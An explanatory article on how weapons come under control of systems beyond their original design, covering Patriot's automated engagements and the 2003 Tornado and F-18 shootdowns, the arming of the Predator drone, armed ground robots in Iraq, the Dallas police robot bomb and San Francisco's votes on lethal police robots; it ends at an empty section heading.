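# How autonomous systems come to control weapons outside their original design

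## How software comes to fire a weapon, and what counts as outside the design

Weapons integration is the work of connecting a weapon to a vehicle, computer or network that can aim or fire it. Engineers usually plan the connection from the start, designing and testing the vehicle, software and weapon together before officials approve the system for particular uses. But someone can later add missiles to a drone built to take pictures, and a program written for one job can end up controlling a weapon its programmers never had in mind. The machine then controls a weapon that nobody designed or approved it to use.

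Lethal actuation is the final physical act that launches, drops or detonates a weapon. A program can find or recommend a target without being able to fire anything. The platform is the vehicle or mount that carries the weapon.

### From sensor to release

In an air-defence battery, for example, the sequence begins when a radar detects something moving. Software combines the echoes into a track, which appears on a screen as a symbol with a height, speed and heading. Radars also produce false tracks, and at this stage an operator can catch one only by being suspicious or by checking a second sensor.

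Software then identifies the track. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems, describes how the US Army's Patriot missile system sorts tracks into aircraft, ballistic missiles and other classes by flight profile, point of origin and whether the object is keeping to the airspace rules. An operator can overrule the classification with information from outside the system, such as a flight plan or a call from headquarters.

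Selection is the choice of which track to attack. Software may rank the candidates and leave the choice to the operator, or nominate one for approval. Authorisation is the decision to use force against the chosen target under the rules of engagement (standing orders on when troops may fire). At release, the computer sends a launch command across the weapon interface, the physical and software link between computer and weapon, and the launcher fires unless an interlock blocks it. An interlock is a device or rule that prevents a dangerous action until a separate condition is met. Some weapons will not fire unless they also receive a separate consent signal. Even after launch, a Patriot operator can abort the missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an Army engineering psychologist who had followed the system for more than 35 years.

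Software can take over most of this chain without changing a weapon's official category. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 paper by Gregory Allen of the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out the Pentagon's 2012 definitions. Under them, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if a person selects the target, even when software acquires, tracks, identifies and ranks potential targets and times the shot.

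Three phrases describe a person's role in the decision to fire. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire until someone acts. With a human on the loop, it fires unless someone stops it. With the human out of the loop, it picks and attacks targets without human involvement once activated. None of this requires modern AI. Israel's Harpy drone, which is decades old, can circle an area for up to nine hours and dive on any radar whose emissions match a stored library, and CSIS cites it as proof that traditional software is enough. Switching Patriot from semi-automatic to automatic mode moves the operator from in the loop to on the loop, so the system fires if the operator does nothing.

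The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, treats the difference between "on" and "out of" the loop as a matter of degree. A commander can always switch off a sentry gun, but the entry classes it as out of the loop because no person can watch and react at the gun's speed. Bode and Watts count an operator who approves a target chosen by a program as on the loop rather than in it, even though nothing fires without the approval, because the operator is only reacting to the program's choice. They argue that under time pressure, approval becomes no more than a brief chance to veto. Hawley's test is easier to apply, since anyone can check whether a weapon fires when the operator does nothing, but Bode and Watts's classification better reflects what the operator can do.

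### Original design scope and five ways out of it

A system's original design scope is the set of weapons, targets, places and degree of autonomy for which its makers built and tested it and officials approved it. Control can pass outside that scope by five routes:

- Someone fits a weapon to a machine that its makers built unarmed.
- A software change moves the choice of target from the operator to the machine.
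- A common interface, meaning a shared standard for connecting parts, lets new software command weapons already in service.
- A general-purpose AI model takes a place between a person's order and the weapon.
- An intruder breaks into the system and takes control.

Apart from the break-in, none of these need involve wrongdoing. An army may do any of the others on purpose, and new testing and approval can widen the scope to match. Problems start when people change a system without treating it as a change. Allen raised a version of this problem for machine learning, asking whether a weapon must go back through review when developers retrain its targeting model on new data. He thought repeating the whole review each time could make the process unworkable, so he proposed that officials instead approve the retraining procedure and say in advance which new features would trigger another review.

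Patriot's automatic mode has a similar history, though it involves no machine learning. An engineer at the prime contractor once told Hawley that the mode's engagement logic came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where a mistake would have done little harm by comparison. Patriot operates lower, in airspace that friendly aircraft also use. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. But in 1991 Iraq fired ballistic missiles that came in too fast for operators to handle step by step, so crews switched to automatic mode, and the Army was pleased with the results.

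The story of the code's origin rests on one remembered conversation, but the Army's later reliance on automation is better documented. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It found that the system's operating protocol was "largely automatic", designed for heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to that war.

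### Approval on paper and approval in effect

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Ali Al Salem air base from a mission over Iraq. It was still 22 March in London, and British documents often give that date. The Royal Air Force names the dead as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The fullest official account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry.

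The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, at just under 18,000 feet, its flight profile met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions. The symbol on the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. But Bode and Watts point out that a narrow profile will miss a real missile that flies a little slower than expected or comes in from another angle.

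The battery's crew did have a check called identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio challenge to which a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The battery sent the challenge and got no answer. But the software also used the lack of an answer as one of the features by which it recognised a hostile missile, so the check was less independent than it appeared, and a fault in the Tornado's equipment made the aircraft look more like a missile to the software. The Board concluded that the IFF had failed without the aircraft's crew knowing, most likely because of a power loss that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all Coalition aircraft used, and the Board judged that this made the accident more likely.

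The crew had about one minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They had no data link to show them the wider air picture. The Board thought that with that picture they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. (It calls the battery's situation "autonomous operation", by which it means a unit working on its own, and the phrase has nothing to do with software choosing to fire.)

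People formally controlled this shot. The crew launched the missile, they had authority to fire in self-defence, and the Board found that they had complied with the rules of engagement. In practice, they had a minute to decide, using the software's label and a check that could only reinforce it. The Army had trained its Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", in the Ministry of Defence's words. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

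Official accounts leave some doubt about whether the Patriot was in semi-automatic or automatic mode. The Ministry says the crew launched the missile, which fits semi-automatic mode, but Bode and Watts write that US forces ran Patriot in automatic mode in both wars against Iraq, as a defence against ballistic missiles. In either mode, the crew would have had the same information and the same minute to act.

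The Board listed eight contributory factors: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, the IFF failures at both ends, flight routes planned without taking the Patriot positions into account, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF. In Parliament, Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, highlighted the failed IFF, the broad classification criteria, and rules of engagement too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that could not identify itself.

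American reviewers focused more on the operators. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had atrophied. The British inquiry described the crew as fully trained, though on generic threats and not on spotting false alarms, while FlightGlobal described them as newly trained. Major General Michael Vane, the Army's air-defence chief, worried about "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Hawley, who led the research that Vane asked for, puts more of the blame on the Army as an institution, which had reduced its crews' experience and training after 1991. If the operators are poorly prepared, he argues, the software in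 practice makes the decisions by itself, even when the rules leave them to people.

The Defense Science Board explains that even a rare error was likely to kill someone, because some 60 Patriot units operated under about 41,000 coalition sorties and had millions of chances to misread a friendly aircraft. By comparison, there were only nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. The panel counted eight as successes and the ninth as a probable one, and no missile did any damage. Automation had done the job the Army wanted from it, which is a real argument for keeping it. The panel still asked for more operator oversight and control, because future wars would again put missiles and friendly aircraft in the same sky.

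More oversight does not guarantee a better decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the target was the enemy. He authorised fire on that target, which no machine had chosen, and two Rangers were wounded. He argues that, at least in ground combat, software should flag contradictions and leave the lethal decision to a person. He allows that autonomous weapons may work in low-clutter settings such as "structured airspace". The Tornado is a difficult case for that exception because it was following the published speed and height procedures for its return to base.

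### Who connected the weapon, who chose the target, who could stop the shot

When people say that a machine "controlled" a weapon, they may mean that it was connected to the weapon, that it chose the target, or that nobody could stop it from firing. The Tornado case shows how these differ. The Army and its contractors deliberately connected the radar, the computer and the launchers, with approval. The software classified the Tornado as a threat, and the crew accepted that classification. The crew could have stopped the shot by waiting, and a better link to headquarters might have given them a reason to wait.

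If police put an explosive on a remote-controlled robot, they connect a weapon that its makers never planned for, but the operator still chooses the target and can still call off the attack. Adding targeting software to an armed drone gives the software the choice of target without changing how the weapon is connected. An intruder can take over the choice of target and also lock out the people who would have stopped the shot.

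Even in one well-documented system, it can be hard to work out who could stop a shot. According to Hawley, after the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They had batteries keep their launchers on standby but leave the engagement software in automatic mode, so standby blocked the launch itself while every earlier step still ran. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. He did not know, or in the rush did not remember, that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. His order therefore authorised the shot, and the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and in Hawley's reconstruction the interceptor's seeker instead found a US Navy F-18, whose pilot died.

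An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the board was using hindsight to judge a man who had followed his training. The Air Force then withdrew Patriot units' authority to engage on their own, even in self-defence, and required its own controllers to approve each shot. That moved the decision to people with a wider view of the sky, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a unit to request approval, and Hawley concluded that the rule in essence took Patriot out of the fight.

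## The Predator drone, a surveillance aircraft given missiles

Unlike Patriot, which was a missile system from the start, the Predator began as an unarmed aircraft. General Atomics, a California company, built it as a light, slow, propeller-driven drone with cameras under the nose. Crews on the ground flew it by remote control, and in the 1990s they used it to send back live video of the ground in Bosnia, Kosovo and Iraq. The US Air Force gave it missiles in 2000 and 2001, more than six years after its first flight. People chose the targets and fired the missiles throughout, so this case is about how the aircraft came to be armed and who had the right to fire its missiles.

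The fullest account is Whittle's *Predator's Big Safari* (2011), based on interviews with many of the people involved. The Air Force Association's think tank published the paper, and Whittle treats the project as an Air Force success story, so his judgements should be read with more caution than his dates.

The Predator's makers had a wider use in mind for it than anyone had approved. Thomas Cassidy, who ran the General Atomics aircraft business, told Whittle that he had thought about weapons from the beginning, and the wings already had mounting points for light loads. But the Pentagon had ordered a reconnaissance aircraft, and according to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*, Congress had restricted the Navy-run office in charge of drones to "nonlethal" ones.

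### Why the Air Force wanted a weapon on it

The idea of arming the Predator took hold during NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999. Allied pilots mostly stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid Serb missiles, and cloud often hid the ground from them. Predators could fly below the cloud and send video to controllers at a command centre in Italy. The pilots could not see the video, so the controllers had to guide them to a tank by describing nearby buildings and terrain, which rarely worked.

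On 14 April the Air Force told an office called Big Safari to put a laser designator on the Predator within three weeks. A laser designator marks a target with a spot of laser light that a guided weapon can follow. Big Safari modified aircraft quickly and was exempt from most of the usual studies, reviews and tests. By 4 May its modified Predator was marking targets on a test range. On 2 June a Predator crew over Kosovo watched a Serb military vehicle drive into a building and marked the building with the laser, and an A-10 attack aircraft bombed it. The Predator was now part of a strike, though the pilot of another aircraft still released the weapon.

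After the war, Air Combat Command, which ran the Predator fleet, removed the lasers because they were not an official requirement. General John Jumper, who had suggested the laser while commanding US air forces in Europe, took over Air Combat Command in early 2000 and was furious when he found out. On 1 May 2000 his headquarters announced that it would arm the Predator, calling this "the next logical step".

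Jumper wanted to hit targets that would be gone before another aircraft arrived. The White House had a similar problem with Osama bin Laden, whom it had been trying to capture or kill since al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in 1998. According to the 9/11 Commission, the Navy kept ships ready to fire cruise missiles into Afghanistan while officials waited for reliable intelligence. In September 2000 an Air Force team began flying unarmed Predators there for the CIA. Twice that month the video showed a tall man in white who analysts thought was probably bin Laden. The second time, Whittle writes, no submarine was in position to fire. Even with one in place, the national security adviser, Samuel Berger, wanted evidence that bin Laden would stay where he was. Arming the Predator itself would shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it.

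Documents in the National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014), which Whittle obtained for a later book, show that Jumper announced his plan to arm the Predator nearly two months before the CIA's director agreed even to the unarmed flights. Later accounts still often credit the CIA with arming the aircraft. Whittle thinks White House pressure over bin Laden probably explains why the project became so urgent after Jumper's announcement.

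### Fitting the missile

Jumper chose the Hellfire, a laser-guided missile that the Army had designed for helicopters to fire at tanks. It weighed about 100 pounds, the Army had thousands in stock, and crews had already used it in combat. The Air Force's own candidates were years from production. In July 2000 Jumper's planners offered him a three-month schedule with high technical risk or a nine-month schedule with medium risk. He told them to do both and gave them $3 million.

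Big Safari's director, William Grimes, asked the Army's experts whether he could fire their missile from a Predator "without knocking it out of the sky". Nobody was sure. Engineers calculated that the exhaust would clear the aircraft quickly enough to do no harm, but they had to strengthen the wings and adapt the launcher so that the departing missile would not tear off a wing. They also needed a new camera turret with a laser, and software to connect the missile to the aircraft's flight computer. The missile's own software needed changes too, because helicopters fired it from below 2,000 feet and the Predator usually flew at about 15,000.

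Legal checks slowed the work. The Air Force needed the consent of congressional leaders to start a new programme, and its lawyers stopped all hands-on work for ten days until that consent arrived in September. The Pentagon took longer to answer an arms-control question, and until it did, the team could not attach a missile to a complete Predator. The engineers therefore took the wings off, rested them on sawhorses, and tested the connection between missile and computer. By 17 October they had done everything they were allowed to do, and they waited more than nine weeks.

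### Was an armed drone a cruise missile?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, banned both countries from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In wording quoted by Air & Space Magazine, the treaty defined a cruise missile as "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that uses aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. The ban covered ground-launched cruise missiles that were also "a weapon-delivery vehicle". The Pentagon had asked for a drone that could work 500 miles (about 800 kilometres) from its launch point. The Predator had no pilot on board, flew on wings and took off from the ground, so only its lack of a weapon kept it clearly outside the ban.

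Article VII of the treaty, as printed in the Los Angeles Times (1987), counted every cruise missile of a given type as a weapon-delivery vehicle once a country had flight-tested one for weapon delivery. If the Predator was a cruise missile at all, a single test shot might have brought the Air Force's whole Predator fleet under the ban, including the aircraft that carried only cameras.

The State Department's lawyers concluded that an armed Predator would be a banned missile. Emails in the National Security Archive show that the opinion alarmed the Air Force. One officer warned of a "serious setback" to its plans for armed drones, and Jumper urged the Air Force chief of staff not to allow the opinion "to stand or to ripen". Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, had been a State Department official when diplomats negotiated the treaty. He argued that the Predator was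 not a cruise missile, because it had no warhead and was a platform with landing gear that its crew expected to bring home.

On 21 December 2000 the Pentagon certified that arming the Predator was permissible. The government still kept its written reasons classified in 2014. Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* reprints the State Department's later public answer to Russian complaints. The US held that "missile" in the INF Treaty means a one-way system, and that the treaty therefore did not limit armed drones that return and fly again.

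The Russian Foreign Ministry says it has objected since 2001 that heavy armed drones "fully come under the definition" of a ground-launched cruise missile in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, repeated the charge in February 2019 as both countries were suspending the treaty, according to the American Society of International Law. He dated the breach to 1999, but by Whittle's chronology the Predator carried a laser and no weapon that year. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019 with the dispute unresolved.

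Russia had a good case on the wording, because the definition does not require that the vehicle be lost when it is used, and the State Department's own lawyers had first read it in much the same way. But the American reading fits the treaty's purpose better. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the negotiators were trying to remove nuclear missiles such as the Soviet SS-20 and the American Pershing II from Europe. A slow drone with a 100-pound anti-tank missile posed no comparable threat. Still, the final decision came from a committee inside the Defense Department, which wanted the drone.

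### The test shots

The work went quickly once the treaty question was settled. On 23 January 2001, at the Navy's China Lake range in California, the team chained a Predator to a concrete pad on top of a small mountain and fired a Hellfire without a live warhead. It hit a tank three miles away. On 16 February, over a range in Nevada, a crew fired another inert missile from a Predator in flight and hit a tank about six inches from the centre of its turret. A laser on the ground marked the target for both shots. On 21 February, the crew marked the tank with the Predator's own laser and hit it with a live missile from 2,000 feet.

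FlightGlobal counted three successful shots from the air, while Whittle describes two. The tests were easy because the tanks were standing still, the aircraft was low enough for an ordinary Hellfire, and the crew controlled the aircraft over a direct radio link instead of by satellite. In late May the team began firing from progressively greater heights, up to the Predator's normal 15,000 feet.

The Hellfire missile could hit a tank, but it could not necessarily kill a man in a house. The CIA paid for a mud-brick building at China Lake as a stand-in for bin Laden's residence, and the team put plywood figures inside it. The Hellfire went through the wall and buried itself in the ground, so anyone not very close to the explosion would probably have survived. According to the 9/11 Commission, the version the Air Force was planning until mid-2001 could not hit a moving vehicle. Work on the warhead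 continued through the summer, and Jumper told the Commission that problems with the equipment persisted after that.

### "Who takes the shot?"

While the engineers worked, officials argued over who would fire the missiles. According to the Commission, the dispute was between the CIA and the whole Defense Department, not just the Air Force as it is often described, and the CIA was also divided internally.

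George Tenet, the CIA's director, doubted that he should be operating an armed aircraft. He asked what the chain of command would be, who would take the shot, and whether the country's leaders were comfortable with the CIA acting outside normal military command. Responsibility for a military strike runs up through the commander to the defence secretary and the president, but nobody had worked out who would answer for a CIA strike. Two of Tenet's senior officials, Charles Allen and A. B. Krongard, said either of them would happily pull the trigger. Tenet was appalled and told them that neither they nor he had the authority to do it.

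They also argued about money. A Predator cost about $3 million, and Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, thought the CIA should pay if one went down on a CIA mission. The CIA disagreed, and its deputy director questioned spending the money before anyone had decided to fly an armed Predator. Clarke complained angrily that the agency could not make up its mind about al-Qaeda.

On 1 August 2001 a committee of deputy cabinet-level officials concluded that the CIA could legally use the Predator to kill bin Laden or one of his deputies. They reasoned that this would be self-defence and so would not break the presidential ban on assassinations. They left their superiors to settle who would pay, who would authorise a strike and who would fire the missiles. The Defense Department's representatives took no position on any of this. On 4 September the cabinet-level officials discussed which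 agency should have the authority to fire, and agreed that the armed Predator was needed but not ready. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, spoke of using it the following spring.

A week later al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington. Within three days a Big Safari team was in Uzbekistan with three armed Predators, and soon afterwards an Air Force crew was flying them over Afghanistan from a control station in the car park at CIA headquarters in Virginia. On 7 October, the first night of the war, the crew followed the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, from his house in Kandahar to a compound in the countryside. The aircraft was flying for the CIA, but General Tommy Franks, the military commander of the war, ordered the crew to fire. The missile destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men whom the Americans assumed to be Omar's bodyguards.

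### Whether the reviews came in time

There is a good argument that the system worked. Lawyers delayed the project twice, and the engineers obeyed them even when it meant taking an aircraft apart. The Pentagon answered the treaty question before the first test shot, and officials ruled on the legality of killing bin Laden two months before the first strike. Tenet refused to assume a power that nobody had given him. A commander ordered that strike, and a trained crew carried it out.

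This is convincing on whether the weapon was legal, but much less so on who could use it. The Commission found that the debates did little to speed up or slow down the engineers' work to get the Predator ready. The weapon and the rules for firing it were therefore on separate schedules, and nothing required the rules to be finished first. Officials judged the aircraft unready on 4 September but had it in Uzbekistan ten days later, because the 11 September attacks had made them willing to accept more risk.

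Oversight was also weaker than the list of approvals suggests. On 11 July 2001 the Air Force wrote to ten members of Congress that it was moving $2.275 million "to complete the Hellfire demonstration". According to the National Security Archive, the real purpose was to prepare armed Predators for a possible mission to kill bin Laden. The Pentagon's operational testers had judged even the unarmed version "not operationally effective or suitable", but their annual report came out four months after the first strike.

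In December 2001 Jumper, now the Air Force's chief of staff, approved a requirement to fit Hellfires to every Predator. In 2002 the Air Force changed the aircraft's designation from RQ-1, with R for reconnaissance, to MQ-1, with M for multi-role. That autumn Big Safari added Stinger anti-aircraft missiles in 56 days. Tests of the missiles had been unimpressive, and they were meant mainly to frighten off Iraqi fighter pilots. In December 2002 a Predator crew fired one at an Iraqi MiG-25 and missed, and the MiG shot the Predator down. Air Combat Command did not declare the Predator ready for regular service until March 2005.

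## Bomb-disposal and walking robots fitted with weapons

The Air Force took more than a year to go from announcing an armed Predator to firing one in war, and lawyers reviewed the work along the way. People have armed small ground robots much faster and with much less review. Bomb-disposal robots are especially easy to arm because they are already used to carry explosives. In the two cases where such a robot reportedly killed someone, a person steered it and chose when to use the weapon, so autonomy played no part.

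### Mines on the MARCbot

The MARCbot looks like a toy truck with a camera on a mast. American patrols in Iraq drove it under cars and up to suspicious objects to look for hidden bombs, so they did not have to look themselves or wait for a bomb-disposal team. Singer (2009) reports in *Military Robots and the Laws of War* that one unit fitted its MARCbots with Claymore antipersonnel mines. When the soldiers thought insurgents were hiding in an alley, they sent a robot in first to find and kill them with the mine. Each attack destroyed the robot, which cost about $5,000.

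Singer, an analyst of military technology, thinks this was probably the first time a ground robot injured or killed anyone in battle. He does not name the unit, give a date or say how many people died, so the story is hard to check. He also doesn't mention approval from anyone above the unit. If it happened as he describes, the soldiers connected the weapon, chose the targets and decided when to fire, but nobody had tested the robot and weapon together. The soldiers were relying on a scouting camera to tell an insurgent from anyone else in the alley.

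### SWORDS, the robot that stayed behind sandbags

The Army's official armed robot, SWORDS, had a much slower start. It was a version of the TALON, a tracked bomb-disposal robot made by the Massachusetts company Foster-Miller, with a machine gun in place of its gripping arm. Officials and reporters spelled out the acronym in several ways, all beginning "Special Weapons Observation". A soldier drove the robot and fired the gun by remote control, using its cameras to see.

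Robert Quinn, a Foster-Miller executive, recalled a request to keep the bomb-disposal robot but "put some weapons on it". The Los Angeles Times article *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq* reports that this took engineers only six months and about $2 million, and that in January 2005 the Army planned to send 18 of the robots to Iraq that spring. A year later it had sent none. *Army's Veteran Bomb-Disposal Robot Now 'Packs Heat'* (Gilmore, 2006) reports that an Army sergeant, Jason Mero, was then demonstrating one at the Washington Auto Show.

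Safety testing caused much of the delay. Troops had urgently requested the weapon in 2004, which let the Army buy it faster than usual, but the tests still took two years. Magnuson, in *First armed ground robot readied for deployment*, quotes the programme's officer, Michael Zecca, as saying that the testing "has been a struggle". The main requirement was that the robot fire only when its operator intended. Foster-Miller dates the resulting safety certification to 2006. The Army then hoped to send up to 83 robots, if the Pentagon agreed.

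The US Army sent three rifle-carrying robots to Iraq. *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a paper by an Army lieutenant colonel at the Naval War College, dates their arrival to June 2007. According to a news story from the time, *Rifle toting robots go into battles in Iraq*, they had been in the country since April and were approved for combat in June.

Accounts also differ on what the robots did there. Zecca said soldiers had used them for reconnaissance and street patrols, and Singer later repeated the patrol claim. But Quinn said the Army had put them in fixed positions behind sandbags because its senior leaders did not think it was safe to send them on combat missions. "Why not just put it on a tripod?" he asked in Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*. Quinn's account is more convincing because he was trying to sell the robots and had good reason to say they were out on patrol.

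There is no good evidence that SWORDS ever fired at anyone. An Army project official told Popular Mechanics that the 3rd Infantry Division had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty but had not used the gun in combat. Shay wrote in October 2010 that the Army stopped the trial before the robots had fired a shot.

### What moved, and when

In April 2008 Popular Mechanics wrongly reported that the Army had pulled the robots off the battlefield almost at once. The reason it gave was that a gun had started moving without a command. The story spread quickly, and The Register (2008) wrote of "rattled GIs in Iraq". Kevin Fahey, the Army official the magazine had quoted, then told Wired's defence blog that the robots were still deployed, and Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008) printed the correction.

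Foster-Miller's spokeswoman, Cynthia Black, told the blog that the reports of a gun moving by itself were "an urban legend". She then listed three uncommanded movements, which she said all happened before the 2006 certification. A loose wire caused the first, and a broken soldered joint caused the second. The company responded by adding backup wiring and reinforcing the joints. In the third, testers left a robot running on a steep slope for two and a half hours. When the motor began to overheat, the robot shut it off and slid back down the hill.

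That explanation does not fit everything the Army said. Magnuson, who attended the same conference as the Popular Mechanics reporter, quotes Fahey as saying that the turret had moved without a command and that "everybody lost confidence in it". Fahey blamed the rushed schedule, which had left no time for thorough engineering. Years later, Magnuson gave a third version in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, in which the whole chassis moved by itself at a demonstration for senior officers shortly before the robots left for Iraq. If that version is correct, at least one incident probably came after the certification. Fahey consistently said that the gun had never fired by itself.

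None of these faults involved software choosing a target. But a gun that turns without a command can point at the wrong people, and its operator may fire before noticing. Although the Army had certified and approved the robot, the commanders who had to use it did not trust it and limited it to much less than it was approved to do.

Shay explains why a ground robot was harder to arm than a Predator. A Predator crew in Nevada can see a mountain from far off, so a short delay in the satellite link does no harm. But a robot moving through a tunnel at a slow walk travels about 18 inches in the half-second it takes a picture to reach the United States and a command to come back. Its operator therefore has to be nearby, out of the line of fire but still in the battle. In a city, that means within a few dozen yards, because concrete and steel weaken the radio signal.

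Her main objection was legal. Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan often struggled to tell fighters from civilians, and she argued that arming a robot would make unlawful killings more likely. Supporters of SWORDS could answer that its cameras let the operator look more carefully. One soldier quoted by Singer said he could read name tags at 300 to 400 metres and see whether a man's weapon was on safe. An operator who is not being shot at may also feel less pressure to fire first. Both arguments are reasonable, but the use of three robots behind sandbags provided too little evidence to decide between them.

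Fahey had warned that one bad accident could keep armed robots out of service for 10 to 20 years. No such accident happened, but the Army never funded the 80 further robots it had authorised. Foster-Miller's new owner, QinetiQ, built a successor called MAARS, which performed well in a mock village in 2010. Almost a decade after SWORDS reached Iraq, Magnuson wrote that the US military still had no armed ground robots in its inventory.

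### The Dallas police robot

On the night of 7 July 2016, a gunman named Micah Johnson killed five police officers in Dallas and wounded nine other officers and two civilians, according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016). He then barricaded himself inside a college building. Police fought him for 45 minutes and negotiated with him for about two hours. Police chief David Brown asked his tactical team for a plan that would not put another officer in the line of fire, and went out to brief the public.

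By the time Brown got back, the police had a plan. They would put an explosive charge on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drive the robot to the other side of a wall from Johnson and detonate the charge. "They improvised this whole idea in about 15, 20 minutes," Brown said in WTVR's *How police used robot, explosives to take out Dallas sniper* (2016). He made the final decision. The explosion killed Johnson shortly after 1.30 a.m. on 8 July, according to the time police gave Snopes (2016). It was apparently the first time American police had killed a suspect with a robot.

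The next day the police identified the robot as a Remotec F-5, according to 6abc's *Using Robot to Kill Cop-Shooting Suspect Was 'Last Resort,' Dallas PD Says* (2016). On 11 July they corrected this to an older-style Andros Mark V-A1. They had bought it in 2008 for $151,000. Unlike the MARCbots in Iraq, the robot survived, with minor damage to its arm.

The Dallas police may not have taken this robot outside its original design scope by putting explosives on it. Bomb squads already use such robots to place a small charge next to a suspected bomb and destroy it. The manufacturer, a subsidiary of Northrop Grumman, also advertised mounts for a shotgun, tear-gas dispensers and grenade-type launchers. The police used the robot's ordinary ability to deliver a charge, but their target was a person, which was new.

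This makes such a robot hard to regulate by its equipment. Shay counts a robot as lethally armed only if it carries a device designed to kill, such as a rifle, and she excludes bomb-disposal robots even though some of their tools could kill. By that test, the Dallas robot may never have been armed. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also excludes unarmed platforms, though it would not have applied to a city police force.

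Brown said that other options would have exposed his officers to great danger, and that he would do it again. His critics thought the police could have waited, since Johnson was cornered and away from the public. Dallas Observer's *7 Years After the July 7 Police Attacks in Dallas, 'Killer Robots'* (2023) recounts the argument Joe Pappalardo, who edited the city's weekly newspaper, made at the time that waiting was also risky because Johnson had told police he had explosives. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, was more concerned about the precedent, and warned that "extreme emergencies shouldn't define the scope" of what police may do in more ordinary situations.

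Joh's point holds even if Brown's decision was right. Brown had five dead or dying officers and an armed man who said he wanted to kill more, and a commander could reasonably have ordered a marksman to shoot. But no one has cited a Dallas rule about killing with a robot, and without one the next commander had no guidance on how serious an emergency must be to justify the tactic. Popular Science's *Police Used Bomb Disposal Robot To Kill A Dallas Shooting Suspect* also reports researcher Matt Blaze's warning that a robot's security against hackers matters more once police have used it as a weapon.

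The Dallas Observer reported in July 2023 that fears of many departments copying the tactic had mostly not come true. It said few standoffs call for blowing up a robot and the robots are expensive, with neighbouring police forces having paid between $160,000 and $280,000 for theirs. Dallas kept the option, and its police said Texas law allowed it.

### San Francisco's two votes

San Francisco tried to regulate the use of lethal police robots in advance. On 29 November 2022, its Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a police equipment policy that allowed officers to kill with remote-controlled robots, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots 22-172* (2022). The policy required that lives be in imminent danger and that officers had found they could not stop the threat with other kinds of force or by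 calming the situation. Police chief William Scott called using robots this way "a last resort option".

The supervisors had to vote twice to make the policy law, as ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate* explains, and opponents organised protests in the week between the votes. On 6 December the Board reversed itself and banned the police from using robots to kill. Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots patrol* (2022), an Associated Press story, calls the second vote unanimous, but the ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposed the policy, and the digital-rights group EFF both report it as 8 to 3. The ACLU also says that five supervisors changed sides, which would have left three of the original eight in favour and so fits the 8 to 3 count.

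The Board also sent the policy back to a committee for revision and more public comment, so it had not ruled out another version. Elected officials had debated the rejected draft's conditions in public before anyone needed them, which was an advantage over Dallas, where police made up the procedure during the standoff. Opponents of the draft could reply that written permission makes a rare act easier to repeat. The ban avoids that, but it also leaves San Francisco's police without authority to do what the Dallas police did, even in the same circumstances.

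### The pledge by makers of general-purpose robots

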